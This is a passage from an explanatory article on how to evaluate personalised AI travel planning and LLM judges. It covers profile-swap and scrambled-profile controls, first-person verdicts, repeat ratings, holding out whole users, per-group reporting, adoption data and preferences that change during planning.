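A score may also stay the same because the scale is too coarse. *PersEvalBench* (2026) reports a test of five judge models on 403 pairs of responses, in which one response used a person's history appropriately and the other misused it. When the judges scored each response separately from 1 to 5, they scored the appropriate one higher in 63.0% of pairs, tied the two in 35.9%, and scored the wrong one higher in only about 1%. When they saw both responses together, they chose correctly 89.0% of the time. If a judge gives tied scores in a swap test, it is therefore worth repeating the test with pairwise choices.

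The replacement profile needs to be chosen carefully, because a random stranger's history differs in subject matter as well as taste, as Romanova and colleagues showed. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses graded replacements, from another user's record with similar content, to a random user's record, to a whole profile. It also checks whether the matching procedure alone could create an apparent effect.

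A scrambled profile is another useful control. Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench Pro*, a benchmark built from real conversations with a Chinese AI assistant, compared replies written with and without a user's profile. An evaluator model that couldn't see the profile preferred the generic reply 62.5% of the time. With the true profile, this fell to 54.8%. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of that shift, and Hong and colleagues conclude that the shift came from matching the profile to the user. But 43% of it remained with the wrong profile, so only about 4.4 of the 7.7 points clearly depended on having the right one. (The true share may be higher, since some scrambled profiles would have resembled the real ones by chance.)

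The evaluator should also change an irrelevant detail, such as the make of the traveller's phone, and check that the verdict stays the same. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three people judged whether each of a user's attributes was relevant to a given prompt. They marked about 20% as relevant, while LLM judges marked 40% to 60%.

### Ask the person who made the request

A judge could pass the swap test by applying a stereotype consistently, for example by choosing Plan B for everyone who is retired. To detect this, the evaluator needs the travellers' own verdicts. Dong and colleagues call this first-person evaluation and describe it as the gold standard for personalisation. In third-person evaluation, outsiders judge from a description of the person. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) points out that these outsiders "lack direct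 access to a user's true preferences".

Researchers still often validate their judges against outsiders. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports that its LLM judge matched the majority of human annotators in 90.14% of comparisons. The nine annotators were computer science graduate students who had read the users' profiles. On the survey questions used by Dong and colleagues, even confident outsiders matched the person's own answer only 71% of the time. Suppose a judge agreed with outsiders 90% of the time, the outsiders were right about the person 63% of the time, as they were overall in that study, and the judge's disagreements were unrelated to the outsiders' errors. The judge would then be right about the person in only:

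0.90 × 0.63 + 0.10 × 0.37 = 60% of cases

For a first-person test, the evaluator recruits people who have a trip to plan and asks each to write a request. Each traveller then chooses between two plans without knowing which system made which. The trips have to be personal, but the results must be comparable. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) solved a similar problem in a study of workplace communication by giving participants scenarios that were relevant to them but shared an underlying structure, such as the same stakes and balance of power. In a travel test, everyone could choose their own destination but compare three pairs of plans, one differing in pace, one in familiarity and one in cost.

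To pass, the judge should predict the travellers' choices better than the best rule that ignores the person. Suppose 120 of 200 travellers choose the packed plan, so the rule "always packed" is right 120 times. If the judge is right 136 times and disagrees with the rule on 40 travellers, the judge must be right on 28 of those and the rule on 12. If there were no real difference between the two, a split at least that uneven would happen about 2% of the time, so the judge passes.

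Hong and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 800 pairs of chatbot replies, using the users' own behaviour as the reference. Without profiles, 18 general-purpose models matched the users on 55% to 65% of pairs. A model trained on users' preferences matched them on 76.9%, and on 81.9% when it also had the profile. Profiles helped mainly when the replies differed in style, where they raised accuracy by an average of 10.7 points. On the other pairs they made little difference on average. A travel test therefore needs enough pairs on which people's tastes differ, or even a good personalised judge will appear to gain nothing from the profile. (Some of the reference preferences come from users who asked for a new reply, which is weaker evidence than a direct choice.)

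### Ask again later

Asking travellers to judge some pairs twice can help distinguish settled preferences from slips, as it can with experts. The evaluator shows them these pairs again a week later, in reverse order. To pass, travellers should agree with their own earlier choices clearly more often than with other people's.

Suppose 82 of 100 travellers repeat their choice, while two different travellers agree only 55% of the time. This passes, and it also shows how accurate a judge could be. If each traveller has a settled preference and departs from it with probability e on each occasion, then:

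(1 − e)² + e² = 0.82, which gives e = 0.10

A judge that predicted every settled preference correctly would still match only 90% of single answers. If the judge under test matches 72%, its score is (72 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50), or 55%, of the way from the 50% expected from guessing to that limit.

A further rating after the trip would measure something else, namely whether the travellers were right about what they would enjoy.

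### Hold out whole travellers

A judge may do well for people whose earlier choices were in its training data and badly for new people. If the evaluator splits the data by request, the same traveller can appear in both the training set and the test set. Keeping all of a traveller's requests in the same set is safer.

Suppose 200 travellers have each made ten choices. A judge trained on eight choices from every traveller and tested on the other two gets 78% right. When the same judge is trained on 160 travellers and tested on the other 40, it gets 66% right, while the person-blind rule "always packed" gets 65%. Both tests contain 400 choices. To pass, a judge must beat the person-blind rule on new travellers by more than the margin of error, so this one fails.

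Romanova and colleagues found a drop like this in their news-classification task. Showing the model a user's history raised accuracy by 3.7 points for people in the training data but by only 0.8 points for new people, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. They also trained a model with each user's history consistently replaced by the same similar user's history. Its accuracy was 78.9% with the replacements, almost the same as the 79.4% for a model trained with users' own histories, but fell to 76.1% when it was given the users' own histories. The model may have learned to use each history to identify the user, although it could also have learned from what the replacement histories contained.

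Qu and colleagues split their travel specialists' verdicts at random by pair when they chose TripScore's weights. The 203 specialists gave about 22 verdicts each, so many of them probably contributed both to choosing the weights and to testing them. Agreement might be lower with new specialists.

Testing a judge that reads a person's history also requires splitting each person's data. For example, He and colleagues took their examples from 40 of each rater's judgements and tested the model on the other 60.

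### Report each group separately

Suppose a judge is right for 336 of 400 brisk travellers and 46 of 100 slow ones. Its overall accuracy is 76.4%, but for slow travellers it is no better than guessing. The evaluator should choose the groups in advance, preferably by taste as well as age or nationality, and require the judge to beat guessing in each one.

In the tests by Hong and colleagues, the evaluator model's preference for replies written with the profile varied with how users give feedback. It preferred those replies in 62.8% of comparisons for users who give a lot of feedback and 61.3% for critical users, but in only 39.5% for users who never give feedback and 38.1% for those who give a little. The last two groups made up 65.6% of users, so the overall figure was 45.2%. With each group weighted equally, it was about 50%. Because a model judged on the users' behalf, these results don't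 establish what users who never give feedback want, but they show how much the mix of users can affect the overall figure.

Results for small groups are imprecise, and differences between individuals are even harder to measure. In one model that Romanova and colleagues tested, a tenth of the users accounted for 51% of the total effect of swapping histories. But each user had only about five test questions, and the effect would have looked almost as concentrated even if it had been the same for everyone.

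### What adoption captures

Few developers can question hundreds of travellers, but a company with a live product can observe what its users do. Qu and colleagues compared their trained planner with the commercial model their application previously used. Across about 539,000 itineraries, users adopted 16.1% of the new planner's plans and 7.35% of the old one's. The margin of error for the difference is about 0.2 percentage points if the itineraries are independent, but it will be somewhat larger in practice because one user can request many plans.

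This is good evidence that users found the new plans more acceptable. The requests were their own, and accepting a plan is a more practical commitment than rating it 4 out of 5. The gain probably didn't come only from following instructions better. Among plans that satisfied the user's stated constraints, users adopted 32.6% of the new planner's plans and 18.9% of the old planner's.

Adoption is weaker evidence of personal fit. Suppose 80% of users are brisk and 20% are slow, and both groups adopted 7.35% of the old plans. A new planner that gave everyone a packed trip might raise adoption to 19.5% among brisk users and lower it to 2.5% among slow ones. The overall rate would be:

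0.8 × 19.5% + 0.2 × 2.5% = 16.1%

This is the rate Qu and colleagues observed, but in this example the slow users are worse off. Reporting adoption by group would reveal the problem. A stronger test would randomly assign users to plans made with or without their profile.

People may also adopt a plan for reasons that have little to do with its contents, such as how quickly it appears. In offline tests, the new planner took about 15 seconds per plan, compared with 25 to 28 for GPT-5.4. Qu and colleagues don't name the old commercial model, but if it was also slow, some users may have left before seeing its plan.

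Adoption also doesn't measure what happens afterwards. A traveller may accept Plan A and be exhausted by the second day, or reject a plan but use three of its restaurant suggestions. To find out, the company could contact a random sample of users after their trips and ask what they followed, what they changed and whether they would want a similar plan again.

### Past behaviour as evidence of preference

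A user's past behaviour can also show what they want before a plan exists. *Behavior2Trip*, from August 2026, tests whether an agent can infer preferences from a record of clicks, favourites and bookings. If a user asks only for three days in Beijing but has previously booked Hunan restaurants and five-star hotels, the agent should look for spicy food and a luxury hotel. The benchmark has 11,400 tasks, with an average of 39.8 past actions in each.

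The requests come from the logs of a large Chinese travel platform, but the histories are artificial. The researchers used real logs to choose 14 attributes, such as cuisine and hotel class, and built user profiles from them. Gemini 3 Flash then played each user. It could click on places that didn't fit the profile, but every favourite and booking had to match it. The researchers then paired each artificial history with a real request. A high score therefore shows that an agent can recover the profile behind a history, but not that it can work out what the person who wrote the request wanted. Real bookings also don't always match a person's preferences. Someone may stay in a two-star hotel because an employer chose it or everything else was full.

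The tasks are hard even with these tidy histories. On the most difficult ones, GPT-4.1 met every rule in 0.5% of cases, and a 14-billion-parameter model trained for the benchmark did so in 5.0%. An LLM judge gave much higher pass rates, 28.2% for GPT-4.1 and 74.3% for the trained model. Only a comparison with real travellers could show which measure is more accurate.

The rules are part of the problem, since 22 of the 32 are the same for everyone. These shared rules forbid repeating a restaurant or leaving a gap of more than two hours between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. Plan B would break them by repeating a restaurant for its second dinner or by leaving an afternoon free, even if the slow traveller's history showed a booking at that restaurant every year.

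The histories reduced the need for questions. To do as well without them, an 8-billion-parameter version of the trained planner needed about two rounds of clarification on easy tasks, three on medium ones and five on hard ones. But GPT-4.1 played the user, and a real traveller may not yet know the answers to the planner's questions.

### Preferences that form during planning

Interviews that Sun and colleagues published in September 2026 show that people discovered and revised their preferences as they planned. One traveller preparing for a trip to Japan saw a picture of red maple leaves and began looking for places that would still have autumn colour when she visited. Another wanted child-friendly restaurants, but realised what she meant by that only when she read a review that described one as extremely noisy. Some travellers also left decisions open on purpose. One had waited a long time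 for tables on an earlier trip, so she preferred to choose restaurants when she arrived. A benchmark that requires every meal to be planned would mark her plan as incomplete.

A single-turn score can therefore measure how well a first draft fits what the traveller has said or shown so far, but not how good the final plan will be. A judge using a profile written before the traveller saw the maple leaves might mark down a plan full of autumn gardens, and would give no credit to a first draft that introduced her to the idea.

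Single-turn tests may exaggerate the value of a profile as well. In the tests by Hong and colleagues, the evaluator model chose the reply written with the profile 50.2% of the time at the start of a conversation, 42.7% after one earlier turn and 39.6% after four or more. By then, the conversation probably contained much of the profile's information.

Evaluators can allow for changing preferences by scoring each draft against the preferences that applied at the time, as Trip+ does. If a traveller judges the same plan twice and gives different verdicts, evaluators should also ask why, to tell whether the traveller's preferences have changed ("I've since found out about the maple leaves") or the traveller made a mistake ("I misread the plan").

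The interviews show that such changes happen, but not how often. Sun and colleagues recruited the travellers through their university community, interviewed them in summer 2024, and gave them about half an hour with each of two AI tools. Repeating ratings with a few hundred travellers would give a better estimate of how often the changes happen.

### What an evaluation should report

Bean and colleagues provide a general checklist for people who design benchmarks. An evaluation of personalised plans should also report:

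- who supplied the reference verdicts (the travellers themselves, outsiders or a model), and what they knew about the traveller
- how much the score fell when the judge received the wrong profile, and how the evaluator chose that profile
- the judge's accuracy next to that of the best person-blind rule, and how often travellers repeated their own choices
- whether any travellers in the test also appeared in the training data
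- results for each group, with the number of people and the margin of error
- when the travellers gave their verdicts: at the first draft, on the final plan or after the trip.
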